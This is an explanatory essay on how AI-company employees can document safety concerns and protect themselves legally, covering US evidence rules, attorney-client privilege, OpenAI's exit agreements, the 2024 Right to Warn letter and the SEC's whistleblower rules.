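The company may argue that nobody can testify about a written message without producing it. Federal Rule of Evidence 1004 has an exception for lost originals, which lets OpenAI use the finance chief's memory, and she can rely on it too. Another exception in the rule may suit her better because she doesn't have to show what happened to the thread. She can use other evidence if the company controlled the original, had notice that she would have to prove its contents at the trial, and doesn't produce it. That helps if she suspects that a copy survives in an export she can't see. The rule doesn't rank the substitutes, so her testimony is as admissible as a screenshot, though a jury may trust the screenshot more. If the company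 denies that the message ever existed, the jury normally decides the question under Rule 1008.

Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Her lawyer wants to use the manager's message, "we ship without", to prove that the team skipped the test, which looks like hearsay. But Rule 801(d)(2) excludes a party's own statements from the definition when the opposing side offers them, including statements an employee made about a matter within the scope of his job while he had the job. The manager did not need authority to speak for the company, or to realise that the message was damaging. Her lawyer does need some evidence besides the message that release decisions were part of the manager's work. A rumour from a salesman would probably not meet that requirement.

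She can't use the same rule for her own message because she is the one offering it, but she usually doesn't need to. To prove retaliation, she has to show that she objected and that the company knew. Her message shows both, whether or not she was right about the danger.

Two years later, she may remember the argument but not the time or the exact words. Under Rule 612 she can refresh her memory with the memo and then testify from memory. If she looks at it while testifying, the company is entitled to see it, question her about it and put the parts related to her testimony into evidence. If she reads it only before taking the stand, the judge decides whether fairness requires her to hand it over.

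If rereading the memo doesn't refresh her memory, her lawyer can read it aloud under Rule 803(5), the hearsay exception for a witness's own record. The rule sets no deadline for writing the record, but a note written the same evening is hard to challenge as too late. The memo also quotes what her manager wrote, and that quotation needs its own basis for admission, which Rule 801(d)(2) provides.

If the company says she invented the exchange after it fired her, Rule 801(d)(1)(B) can let the memo in as an earlier statement consistent with her testimony. The Supreme Court held in *Tome v. United States* (1995) that such a statement must predate the alleged motive to lie. A memo from March meets that requirement if the motive began in September. The company could answer that the motive began with the argument itself, so it helps if she wrote the memo before her manager took any action against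 her.

An employee's internal memo can sometimes be used as evidence against the company even if it relies on second-hand information. In *Mahlandt v. Wild Canid Survival & Research Center* (1978), an employee of a wolf sanctuary left a note on its president's door saying that a wolf in his care had bitten a child. He hadn't seen the bite, but the appeals court allowed the note as evidence against the sanctuary because he had written it about a matter within his job. On that reasoning, the researcher could use a colleague's internal memo about the skipped test even if the colleague had only heard about it. A jury could still give the memo little weight, as Sutskever's answers under cross-examination show.

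These are all federal rules. California's version of the employee-statement rule is narrower and generally requires that the speaker had authority to speak for the company, which courts find more readily for senior executives than for team leaders. Many AI companies are in California, so a dismissed employee may end up in state court there. Outside court, formal rules of evidence do not apply in the Labor Department's hearings on Sarbanes-Oxley retaliation complaints, and arbitrators, who hear many employment disputes in private, have wide discretion over what to admit.

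### What makes a memo credible

If a judge admits a memo, the jury will hear it, but the company's lawyers will look for reasons to doubt it.

The people assessing an employee's memo will look first at when she wrote it. A date typed at the top proves little, because anyone can type a date. Outside evidence of the date is better, such as the time stamp on an email to her own lawyer, or dated pages before and after the memo in a bound notebook. If she later remembers something, she should write a new entry with its own date and leave the old one unchanged. Even an innocent correction changes the file's modification date and lets the company ask what else she changed. Once she expects a lawsuit, editing the original could also breach her duty to preserve evidence.

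In the sample memo, the employee separates what she saw from what she suspects. Her suspicion about the launch date is probably inadmissible, since she has no direct knowledge of the manager's reasons, but it does little harm because she labels it as a suspicion. If she had written "he skipped the test to hit the launch date", the company could show that the launch date had moved that week and use the mistake to discredit the rest of the memo. She also says how sure she is of the quotation. If she claimed perfect recall of a chat she can't reread, the company could test her memory and might find errors.

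Naming the other people in the channel matters because they can confirm or contradict her account, and one of them may have kept a record. She should also include facts that hurt her. If she had agreed the week before that the test could wait, the company will probably find out, and it is better for her if the memo already mentions it.

A series of notes about ordinary work is more persuasive than a single memo written the day relations broke down. Still, few people keep work diaries. An employee who starts one because she is worried can say so in the first entry.

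### Confidential information in the memo

A memo can break a confidentiality agreement even if its author copied nothing. These agreements usually protect information regardless of who wrote it down, and OpenAI's complaint about Aschenbrenner was, by his account, about a document he had written himself. Notes can also belong to the employer. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general concluded that memos by James Comey, the former FBI director, about his conversations with President Trump were official records, and that Comey had broken FBI policy by keeping copies at home and passing on the contents of one. Federal officials face stricter rules than private employees, but a company can make a similar claim through its contracts.

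A memo needs detail to be convincing, but every detail may be confidential. The author can record what identifies the event and leave out the technical substance. "The cyber test", the channel's name and the time of the message are enough for a lawyer to ask the company for the right records. The test's method, the model's scores and any weakness it might have revealed add little to proof that the manager waived the test. Even a memo without those details may contain non-public information, so she should keep it private until a lawyer has advised her on who may receive it. One federal court has named note-taking as a safer course than copying files.

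Copying phrases from internal messages is also risky because, if a memo reaches a journalist, a distinctive phrase from a small channel may point to a handful of people. AIWI lists a February 2026 report, based on a single anonymous source, that OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal Slack messages, emails and documents, and gave it news articles to find out which employees had access to the leaked information.

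### When a note to a lawyer is privileged

An employee has the same privilege with her own lawyer as a company has with its lawyers. If the researcher writes to her lawyer to explain what happened and ask what to do, the letter is privileged, but the Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that the privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts. The company can't demand the letter, but it can ask her at a deposition what the manager wrote, and she has to answer.

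Giving an existing document to a lawyer does not make it privileged. *Fisher v. United States* (1976) established this for papers that taxpayers had passed to their lawyers. When Sutskever's lawyer stopped him from answering questions about copies of the Brockman memo, Musk's lawyer objected that giving copies to lawyers "doesn't make them privileged". That is right as a general rule, though the conversations around the handover may well be privileged. The employee who wrote the sample memo meant it as a record, so it stays open to discovery even if she sends it to a lawyer the next day.

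Notes an employee makes to prepare for a conversation with a lawyer are more likely to be privileged. In *United States v. DeFonte* (2006), a case about a prisoner's private writings, a federal appeals court in New York said that the privilege covers an outline of what a client wants to discuss with her lawyer and later does discuss. Marking a diary "privileged" would not protect it if she never contacted a lawyer. Sending a copy of the notes to a friend would usually end the protection.

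The tool an employee uses to write also matters. In *Holmes v. Petrovich* (2011), a California appeals court held that an employee's emails to her lawyer were not privileged because she had sent them on her employer's computer, under a policy that warned of monitoring. Chatbots are a newer risk, and AI company employees are more likely than most people to use them. Axios' *Musk-OpenAI case shows chatbot evidence risk* reports that in February 2026 a federal judge admitted a criminal defendant's conversations with Claude, which he had held to prepare for talks with his lawyer.

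Court rules also give some protection to documents that a party prepares because she expects litigation, even if no lawyer asked for them. The company can overcome this protection by showing that it has a substantial need for the facts and no other reasonable way to get them. To claim the protection for her March notes, the researcher has to say that she expected a lawsuit in March, and the company will ask why she let messages on her own phone disappear in April.

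It therefore makes sense to keep two documents. One is a factual memo that she should be willing to show a jury. The other is a message to her lawyer, sent from her own device, with her doubts about her case, guesses about people's motives and questions about what she may lawfully keep. She should not reread that message to prepare for testimony, because some courts have ordered witnesses to hand over privileged notes they used to refresh their memory.

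## OpenAI's exit agreements and the 2024 letter asking for a right to warn

Leopold Aschenbrenner gave his account of his dismissal on a podcast, but many people who left OpenAI before him had signed exit agreements that forbade them from doing anything similar.

### What departing employees signed

Before May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a general release, a contract in which an employee normally gives up legal claims against the company. It came with a very broad confidentiality agreement and a non-disparagement clause. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, signers promised never to criticize OpenAI publicly, harm its finances or reputation, or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. OpenAI appears to have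 made this threat since 2017.

In two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days, which left very little time to get a lawyer's advice on a lifelong contract. The release could also have ended the retaliation claim of the researcher who objected to the skipped test. Even a perfect memo of the argument would then have been of little use to her in court.

Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. He had spent two years on the company's governance and safety teams, working mainly on forecasting, and announced his resignation in April 2024 on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. On 11 May he added that the equity he had given up was about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million. He wrote that he wanted to keep his "ability to criticize the company in the future", but the confidentiality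 agreement he had signed on joining OpenAI still limited what he could say.

Vox published the exit terms on 17 May, and the next day Sam Altman said OpenAI would not cancel anyone's vested equity. On 23 May the company told former employees that this applied whether or not they had signed. According to NBC Los Angeles, it also promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from existing ones. It made an exception for mutual clauses, in which the company had also promised not to disparage the employee. Kokotajlo therefore kept his equity, but he could not have known that he would when he refused to sign. OpenAI did not withdraw its confidentiality agreements.

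Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI had released a majority of past employees from the clauses. A LessWrong post estimated that more than 500 people may have signed the agreements, but in 2026 AIWI counted only five who had publicly confirmed their release. The low count is weak evidence that OpenAI broke its promise, since people may have other reasons for silence. According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, one former employee was released but noticed that the ban on mentioning the agreement still seemed to apply. This person spoke about it only after asking HR for permission.

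Altman apologized and said he had not known about the threat to departing employees' equity. Documents leaked to Vox suggest otherwise. According to Gizmodo, he and other senior executives had signed papers containing the terms. His signature doesn't prove that he read the clause, but the leak established that it existed. Every departing employee had received these papers. A departing researcher should keep a copy of any contract the company gives her, even one she refuses to sign, and show it to her lawyer before the signing deadline.

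### The letter and its four requests

On 4 June 2024, thirteen people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind. Seven signed by name. The other six signed anonymously; all were from OpenAI, and four still worked there. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company who signed by name. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, represented the group without charge.

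The signatories complained that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns", except to the companies that might be failing to address those concerns. They asked advanced AI companies to make four commitments.

The letter's first request was that AI companies stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and stop using vested equity to punish critics. OpenAI had agreed to most of this twelve days earlier, but only for itself. Bullock and Arnold point out that, despite this promise, OpenAI and every other AI company remained legally free to offer similar contracts in the future.

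The signatories also wanted a "verifiably anonymous" way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. An OpenAI spokeswoman replied that the company already had an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, which it had opened in April. Reports to that hotline go to the company, so it met only part of the request.

Anonymity also makes retaliation harder to prove, because the company can say it didn't know who made the report. If the researcher uses an anonymous line, she should keep the text she submitted, its date and any case number. These would help her prove that she wrote the report, but she would still need evidence that her manager knew she had written it.

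The third request was for a culture of open criticism in which employees could raise risk-related concerns with the public, the board, regulators and independent experts. The signatories accepted that companies could protect trade secrets and other intellectual property "appropriately", but did not define that word. Unpublished safety results may be trade secrets, so this limit could cover what an employee wants to report.

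Last, the signatories asked companies not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. They agreed that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and should first use an adequate anonymous process once one exists. Until then, they wanted employees to remain free to go to the public. The letter sets no deadline after which a process counts as failed, and names nobody to decide whether it was adequate. An employee who went public could therefore expect the company to argue that she should have waited.

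### Dangers that break no law

The signatories also argued that ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks they fear are not yet regulated.

Bullock and Arnold illustrate the problem with a hypothetical case. A company trains a model that beats its competitors' latest releases. A routine internal test then shows that someone who bypassed the model's safeguards could use it to plan and carry out cyberattacks that would cripple critical infrastructure. The company is under pressure to release the model, so it adds protections that its own staff think are easy to bypass, and it misrepresents the test results in public.

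They write that a prosecutor might find a charge that fits after a disaster, but that it is highly uncertain whether the company has broken the law. If an employee told a government agency in confidence and the company fired her for it, she might have no legal remedy. They expect such gaps with any new technology. When the file-sharing service Napster appeared in 1999, it was unclear whether its practices were legal, and US courts were still settling the status of similar services in 2005.

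The false public statement is probably the weakest point in the example, since misleading investors or customers can be illegal. The argument is stronger for a company that releases a dangerous model without saying anything untrue about it. Some existing laws also protect people who report a danger even when no law has been broken. Besides New York's statute, these laws cover federal employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" and railroad workers who report hazardous conditions. California's SB 53 extends the idea to AI, and a federal bill would as well.

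A good objection to protecting every warning about danger is that researchers often disagree about how risky a model is. Bullock and Arnold also accept that too broad a law might let disgruntled employees take technical secrets to competitors. Protecting only warnings about specific dangers reduces that problem but leaves out some of what the signatories fear. Iskander Haykel, an analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Transformer that a law framed around public health might not clearly cover emerging risks such as AI persuasion.

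The legal test also affects what an employee needs to record. An employee reporting a broken rule can name the rule and say when the team ignored it, but one reporting a specific danger may have to explain what the model can do. That explanation requires scores and methods, which are safest to leave out of a memo kept at home. She can reduce the risk by recording which evaluation showed the danger and where the company stores the results, so that an agency can demand them.

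### What the letter leaves out

The letter contains nothing about keeping records, copying documents or deleting messages. The fourth request comes closest because it concerns sharing confidential information, but someone could do that from memory.

A company could therefore have agreed to all four requests and still dismissed the researcher for downloading the test log, because a promise not to punish disclosure doesn't cover taking files. She might reply that the promise is worthless if she can't keep proof. The letter's wording wouldn't settle that dispute, and a judge might have some sympathy with her argument.

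The 2024 letter's signatories accepted that, where an adequate process exists, an employee should try it first and go public only if it fails. That could take months, and a channel that deletes messages after thirty days would have lost the relevant thread well before the process ended. The employee would then have less evidence when going public than when first raising the concern.

The letter could usefully have asked companies to suspend automatic deletion in the relevant channels once someone raised a safety issue, and to give that person a dated copy of their own report. Neither step would have required the employee to take anything. The signatories may not have mentioned documents because asking for permission to copy files would have given companies an easy reason to refuse the whole letter.

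### The case for confidentiality, and the critics

AI companies have serious reasons to keep information secret, including national security and competition. When OpenAI (2026) announced its revised policy on raising concerns in January 2026, it distinguished between raising a concern and revealing trade secrets. It cited the implications of its technology for US national security and said that confidentiality agreements still prohibit current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, subject to their right to make protected disclosures. Transformer reports that executives fear letting staff freely release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing.

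Companies also need employees to argue openly. OpenAI's policy encourages staff to discuss safety in research meetings and launch reviews, because judging a concern often requires a lot of context. Employees who expect a colleague to publish their half-formed doubts will probably stop writing them down. Managers have some reason to worry about this, since Ilya Sutskever's memo on Altman included many screenshots from Mira Murati.

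These reasons are stronger for some kinds of information than for others. Publishing model weights or a working attack method could do real damage. Revealing that a team skipped a test gives little to a foreign spy or a competitor, though it may embarrass the company badly. The letter's third and fourth requests already addressed much of the companies' concern by protecting trade secrets and discouraging unnecessary disclosure.

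Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) found the allegations thin. Kokotajlo made only one specific complaint in the New York Times article published the same day. He said some employees thought that Bing, Microsoft's search engine, had begun using a new GPT-4 version that had not been properly tested. Microsoft denied it at the time. Platformer added that people who sign such letters rarely connect their general fears to particular products and decisions.

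Platformer also noted that confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail. That fits Kokotajlo's statement in May that he was still under a duty of confidentiality. It doesn't fully explain it, since Aschenbrenner published a 165-page paper on the dangers of superintelligence the same day. But an argument about where AI is heading needs no internal facts, while an allegation about a particular release usually does. With Bing, readers had to weigh employees' beliefs against a company's denial. A dated record of who had approved the release would have helped them much more than another signature.

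### What the companies' policies say now

OpenAI (2024) published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, becoming the first leading AI company to do so. Employees could report to government agencies and give them "documents or other information". The company also asked staff not to conduct their own investigations.

OpenAI's (2026) revised version, dated 12 January 2026, is more detailed and in some ways more generous. It has a separate category for AI safety concerns, which includes gaps in testing and failures to follow the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for models with dangerous capabilities. The researcher could therefore use it to report the skipped test even if no law required the test. Employees may go to outside authorities without telling OpenAI first, and the company no longer asks them not to investigate.

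However, the section on outside reports no longer mentions documents. They appear instead in the list of misconduct, where OpenAI's examples of theft include "taking OpenAI's documents outside of our IT system, unless protected by law". An employee who relies on that exception has to predict how a court would apply it to her case. The same list includes using unapproved communication channels and failing to keep records under a legal hold. The researcher could cite those rules against a manager who moves a discussion to Signal, but the company could cite the rule on unapproved channels against her if she does the same.

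The policy is also of limited use to the researcher. OpenAI promises an update on misconduct reports within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances, but sets no deadline for safety concerns and does not treat their review as a formal investigation. Its definition of retaliation excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Her company blamed her dismissal on poor performance, so that exclusion would be central to the dispute.

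A case from the same month shows how hard such disputes are to settle. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her concerns played no part. She denies the accusation.

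AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the new version the most comprehensive that any leading AI company had published, but warned that OpenAI's promises may not be legally binding because most US employers can dismiss staff at will. OpenAI also does not rule out claiming legal privilege over discussions of a report.

In July 2024 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had been removing non-disparagement terms from its standard severance agreements since 1 June, and that anyone who had signed such terms was free to say so. Anthropic later released a policy, public by 27 January 2026, on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety rules for advanced models. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a survey of AI companies, Anthropic answered that its agreements contained no confidentiality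 or non-disparagement clauses that could deter disclosures about AI risk.

Google DeepMind told the Institute that its clauses limited only public disclosure and did not restrict reports inside the company or to regulators. It also ticked the box for full protection of outside disclosures, on a question that mentioned journalists and civil-society groups. These answers are hard to reconcile, and the company did not explain them. It pointed to Google's public Code of Conduct and several internal policies, but in January 2026 AIWI still listed it among the companies that had not published a whistleblowing policy.

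The survey relied on companies' own reports, and none of its questions dealt with copying documents or keeping records. Judging by their answers, an employee of Anthropic or Google DeepMind would know more about whom she may tell about a concern than about which records she may keep.

In early October 2026 OpenAI parted ways with three safety researchers whom it accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Common Dreams, *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*), but did not say what they had shared or with whom. Karl Koch, who runs AIWI, argued in Fortune that the firings showed the danger of letting AI companies police themselves (*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, 2026).

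OpenAI's policy protects reports to public authorities, which do not include private safety groups. The 2024 signatories asked for protection for employees who go to a qualified independent organisation, but only if trade secrets were protected, so their proposal might not have covered the three researchers either. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders put questions to independent specialists anonymously, without revealing confidential information, before deciding what to do.

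## The SEC's whistleblower rule: Frances Haugen's documents and the complaint about OpenAI

OpenAI accused the three researchers it parted ways with in October 2026 of sharing confidential information with a private safety group. A company can usually enforce a confidentiality agreement against that kind of disclosure, but it has much less power over an employee who goes to the SEC, the federal agency that polices what companies tell investors. The SEC's Rule 21F-17(a), in force since August 2011, forbids anyone to "impede an individual from communicating directly" with the agency's staff about a possible breach of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

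Suppose the researcher who objected to the skipped cyber test has promised in writing never to reveal non-public information, and her company has told investors that it runs that test before every release. She may still report this to the SEC without the company's permission. But only the SEC can enforce the rule, so she can't sue the company for breaking it.

### How the SEC has used the rule

KBR, an engineering contractor, was the first company to pay a penalty for a confidentiality agreement that broke the rule. In internal investigations, it had witnesses sign a statement warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the interview without the legal department's approval. KBR paid $130,000, according to *Rule 21F-17 Violations*, a guide by KKC, Stephen Kohn's law firm, which represented the whistleblower. Later penalties varied widely.

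| Year | Who paid | What the SEC objected to | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | KBR | Witnesses needed the legal department's approval to speak | $130,000 |
| 2022 | Brink's | Staff owed $75,000 in damages for disclosures without approval | $400,000 |
| 2023 | Monolith Resources | Departing staff gave up SEC awards | $225,000 |
| 2023 | D. E. Shaw | Confidentiality terms made no exception for the SEC | $10 million |
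| 2024 | J.P. Morgan Securities | Clients who took settlements could not approach the SEC themselves | $18 million |
| 2026 | Foot Locker | Departing staff gave up SEC awards | $148,000 |

The SEC can find a violation without showing that anyone kept quiet. Foot Locker's exit agreements expressly allowed former employees to take part in an SEC investigation but made them give up any award, the share of the penalties that the SEC pays to whistleblowers whose information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026), the SEC order that settled the case, found that about 148 people had signed between July 2020 and June 2024. The SEC knew of nobody who had stayed silent as a result, but it still found a violation because the clause made people choose between severance pay and a possible award.

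The rule also reaches private companies, which most AI developers were until recently. The SEC has applied it to Monolith, an energy and technology company with no listed shares. In 2022 it fined David Hansen, a co-founder of the private fraud-detection start-up NS8, $97,523 for helping to cut off an employee's access to the company's computer systems after the employee complained that it was overstating its customer numbers. An AI company that locks a researcher out of its systems just after she mentions the SEC could face the same charge, so she should note when she lost access and what she had said beforehand. Writing about a case in which firms had silenced their clients, the lawyer Keith Paul Bishop observes that the rule could seemingly apply to anyone (*Does The SEC's Jurisdiction Really Extend To Any Person?*).

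Foot Locker was the first case of this kind under Paul Atkins, who became SEC chair in April 2025, and it appears to be the only one so far. One settlement is weak evidence that the agency will keep bringing such cases, although a law firm's commentary, Regulatory Oversight's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026), treats it as a sign that it will. The penalty works out at $1,000 per agreement, well below many earlier penalties, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026). The SEC is also bringing fewer cases overall. National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026) counts 348 enforcement actions in the year to September 2026, down from 456 a year earlier and 784 in 2023.

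However, the SEC brought the Foot Locker case even though, as the law firm Pillsbury notes, there was no apparent fraud or harm to investors and the company had cooperated. The agency evidently still considers the rule worth enforcing, but penalties of this size will hardly worry a large AI company. Regulatory Oversight adds that companies have settled all of these cases, so no court has decided whether such clauses deter anyone from reporting.

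### What Haugen copied and who received it

Frances Haugen was a product manager at Facebook who worked on election misinformation. Jeff Horwitz, a Wall Street Journal reporter, contacted her in late 2020, around the time Facebook broke up her team. Over the following months she went through Workplace, the company's internal network, where many employees could read research reports, presentations and discussions. She later said she photographed the documents on her screen with her phone. She left in May 2021 with tens of thousands of pages.

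Haugen gave documents to Horwitz, and the Journal began publishing its Facebook Files on 13 September. That month, her lawyers at Whistleblower Aid, a non-profit legal organisation, filed at least eight complaints with the SEC. She revealed her name on the CBS programme 60 Minutes on 3 October and testified before a Senate subcommittee two days later. Her lawyers also gave Congress redacted copies of the SEC material. A group of news organisations obtained those copies and published a second wave of stories, the Facebook Papers, later in October.

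Rule 21F-17 prevented Facebook from using Haugen's confidentiality agreement to block her SEC complaints. It did not protect her for giving documents to the Wall Street Journal, even when they were the same ones she gave the SEC. The news organisations that worked from the redacted copies received the material less directly, after it had gone to Congress.

The SEC has no authority over hate speech or teenagers' mental health, so in each complaint Haugen's lawyers compared what Facebook had told investors and the public with what its own staff had found. They argued that the company had misled investors. The complaint about hate speech cited an internal estimate that Facebook acted on as little as 3 to 5% of it. The company had publicly stressed that, of the hate speech it removed, its systems found more than 90% before any user reported it.

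Both figures can be true, because the first is a share of all hate speech and the second a share of what Facebook took down. Whether Facebook misled investors depends on how a reasonable investor would have understood the public figure and whether it mattered to the value of the shares. Facebook denied misleading anyone, and Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, told investors that the coverage was a coordinated effort to use leaked documents selectively. The SEC has not announced any case against the company over Haugen's complaints.

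Facebook is not known to have sued Haugen. Shortly before she revealed her name, Antigone Davis, the company's global head of safety, told senators that it would not retaliate against the whistleblower for speaking to the Senate, but she did not mention the press. The lack of a lawsuit doesn't show that Facebook would have lost one, since suing would have drawn more attention to the documents and let Haugen's lawyers demand others in discovery. Haugen had already resigned, so the company could not fire her.

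An AI researcher could make the same kind of comparison. Anyone may save the public half, such as a press release or a published safety report, but the internal half is harder to keep. Haugen had months to collect posts that stayed on the company's network. If Facebook had deleted them after thirty days, she would have found much less to photograph.

### The 2024 complaint about OpenAI's agreements

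The evidence in the OpenAI complaint was the paperwork the company had asked employees to sign, so the whistleblowers didn't need internal research. They attached the agreements to a complaint they filed with the SEC in June 2024, a few weeks after Vox published OpenAI's exit terms. On 1 July they followed up with a seven-page letter asking Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, to investigate. The Washington Post obtained the letter from the office of Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator, and made it public on 13 July in *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024).

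The complaint itself is still confidential. Kohn (2024), in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn*, says only that his firm filed it for "one or more employees or former employees". KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from his firm, sets out the letter's allegations:

- OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
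- Employees needed the company's consent before they disclosed confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep the agreements secret, even where the agreements themselves broke securities law.
- Employees had to give up the awards that Congress created for whistleblowers.

If the contracts contained these terms, OpenAI had a serious problem, because the consent requirement closely resembles the one the SEC fined KBR for. The SEC later fined Foot Locker only for a waiver of whistleblower awards. Kohn also told the Post that the agreements threatened employees with criminal prosecution under trade-secret law if they reported violations to federal authorities.

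OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. This answered only part of the complaint, because an employee could be free to criticize OpenAI in public and still need its consent to give confidential information to the SEC. A policy also doesn't clearly override a signed contract, so employees might not know which one the company would apply.

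Grassley (2024) wrote to Sam Altman on 1 August to ask whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive provisions, and how often employees had asked since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities. He asked for the records of each request and whether OpenAI had allowed it. Those records could have shown whether OpenAI applied the consent requirement in practice. He also asked about any SEC investigations of the company.

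OpenAI had not supplied the records Grassley's staff requested in July, according to the Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). A spokeswoman pointed to changes OpenAI made in May and said it had since updated its documents. Altman said OpenAI had never used its right to cancel vested equity.

Kohn said the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the Post could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation. More than two years later, the SEC has announced no action against OpenAI. It normally investigates in private, so it may have closed an investigation, never opened one, or still be working on it. The SEC generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, so its deadline for agreements signed in spring 2024 would be spring 2029. At the rate Foot Locker paid per agreement, the penalty for 500 agreements would be about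 $500,000.

Employees have recovered far more by suing. Chris Baker, a San Francisco lawyer, won a $27 million settlement for Google employees in December 2023. They had claimed that the company used its confidentiality agreements to block whistleblowing and other protected activity, the Post reported.

### What the rule does not cover

The SEC can act on a safety concern only if it involves a possible securities violation, and a dangerous model is not in itself a violation. The researcher has to identify a statement to investors that is false or misleading because the test was skipped. Private companies also make statements to investors, in presentations to venture funds and in offers to buy employees' shares, and the ban on securities fraud applies to them. But these statements are often confidential, and a researcher on a safety team may never see them.

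The statement must also be material, meaning that a reasonable investor would care about it. In May 2026 a federal court in Pennsylvania dismissed the SEC's fraud claims against two fund managers. According to Morrison Foerster, the court found their omissions immaterial because investors already knew about the fund's cash-flow difficulties. An AI company could make a similar argument by pointing to the warnings it gives investors. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), Anthropic warned in its prospectus that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than oversight of it. Such a general warning would be a weak defence for a company that had falsely claimed to have run a particular test.

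The rule makes an exception for legal advice, so a company may enforce confidentiality agreements that cover information from a lawyer's representation of a client. When the SEC decides on an award, its rules also generally exclude anything the whistleblower learned through a privileged communication, with some exceptions, such as when professional rules allow a lawyer to disclose a client's fraud. If the researcher's manager asked the legal department whether the release could go ahead, the researcher should leave out the lawyers' reply and report the decision to release, which she can describe without it.

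People whose main job is compliance or internal audit can usually qualify for an award only if they first report the problem internally and then wait 120 days, unless there is an urgent reason to go to the SEC sooner. It is unclear whether this restriction covers teams that check models against a company's safety framework. If a channel deletes messages after thirty days, any messages in it at the time of the internal report would be gone well before the wait ended.

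If other employees report internally and then go to the SEC within 120 days, the agency treats their information as having arrived on the date of the internal report. The earlier date matters when several people report the same thing, but the employee has to prove that date. If she reported in a chat message that has since expired, she needs some other record of it.

The rule does not cover reports to journalists, campaign groups or private safety organisations, so it did not cover Haugen's disclosures to the Journal. An employee who gives the same document to the SEC and to a newspaper can still face a breach-of-contract claim for giving it to the newspaper.

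The rule also doesn't mention copying documents. John Tye, one of Haugen's lawyers, told 60 Minutes that federal law stops companies from prohibiting employees from sharing internal documents with the SEC. That is a reasonable reading of "communicating", because a report without evidence would be of little use to an investigator. But it doesn't settle whether an employee could lawfully take the documents. The SEC's rules deny awards for information if a US court finds that the whistleblower broke criminal law to get it. Dodd-Frank, the 2010 statute behind the whistleblower programme, protects "any lawful act" in giving the SEC information, and a company's lawyers will argue that taking the files was unlawful. Courts have had to decide when taking documents is acceptable.

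### Who can sue for retaliation

The SEC can fine a company for impeding a report. Dodd-Frank also lets whistleblowers who are fired for reporting sue in federal court for reinstatement and twice their lost pay, usually within six years. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court decided who counts as a whistleblower in these suits.

Paul Somers was a vice president at Digital Realty, a company that owns data centres. He told senior managers that he suspected securities violations, and the company fired him soon afterwards. He had not gone to the SEC, but he argued that Dodd-Frank still protected him because its section on retaliation refers to other laws that cover internal reports. The Supreme Court ruled against him unanimously. Congress had defined a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC, and the justices applied that definition even though it left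 out employees who had raised the problem internally first, as many companies ask them to.

The SEC tightened the requirement in 2020, and an employee must now have given the agency information in writing before the retaliation happens. If the researcher complains to her manager in March, loses her job in September and writes to the SEC in October, she has no Dodd-Frank claim. A phone call to the agency in April wouldn't be enough either. The SEC's online form gives a submission number, which she should keep with a copy of what she sent.

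Dodd-Frank protects employees of private companies, which makes it important for staff at an unlisted AI lab. They can report to the SEC anonymously through a lawyer, but anonymity makes retaliation harder to prove, as it also does for reports to a company hotline. The Supreme Court noted in *Digital Realty* that an employee who reports both internally and to the SEC can sue over retaliation for the internal report. This applies only if another law, such as Sarbanes-Oxley, protects the internal report, which is often not the case at a private company.

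### When an AI company lists its shares

Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law against corporate fraud, protects the internal reports that *Digital Realty* left out. It covers companies that have registered shares with the SEC or must file regular reports with it, along with many of their subsidiaries and contractors. It protects an employee who tells a supervisor about conduct she reasonably believes to be securities fraud, a breach of an SEC rule, or certain other kinds of fraud, even if she has not contacted any agency.

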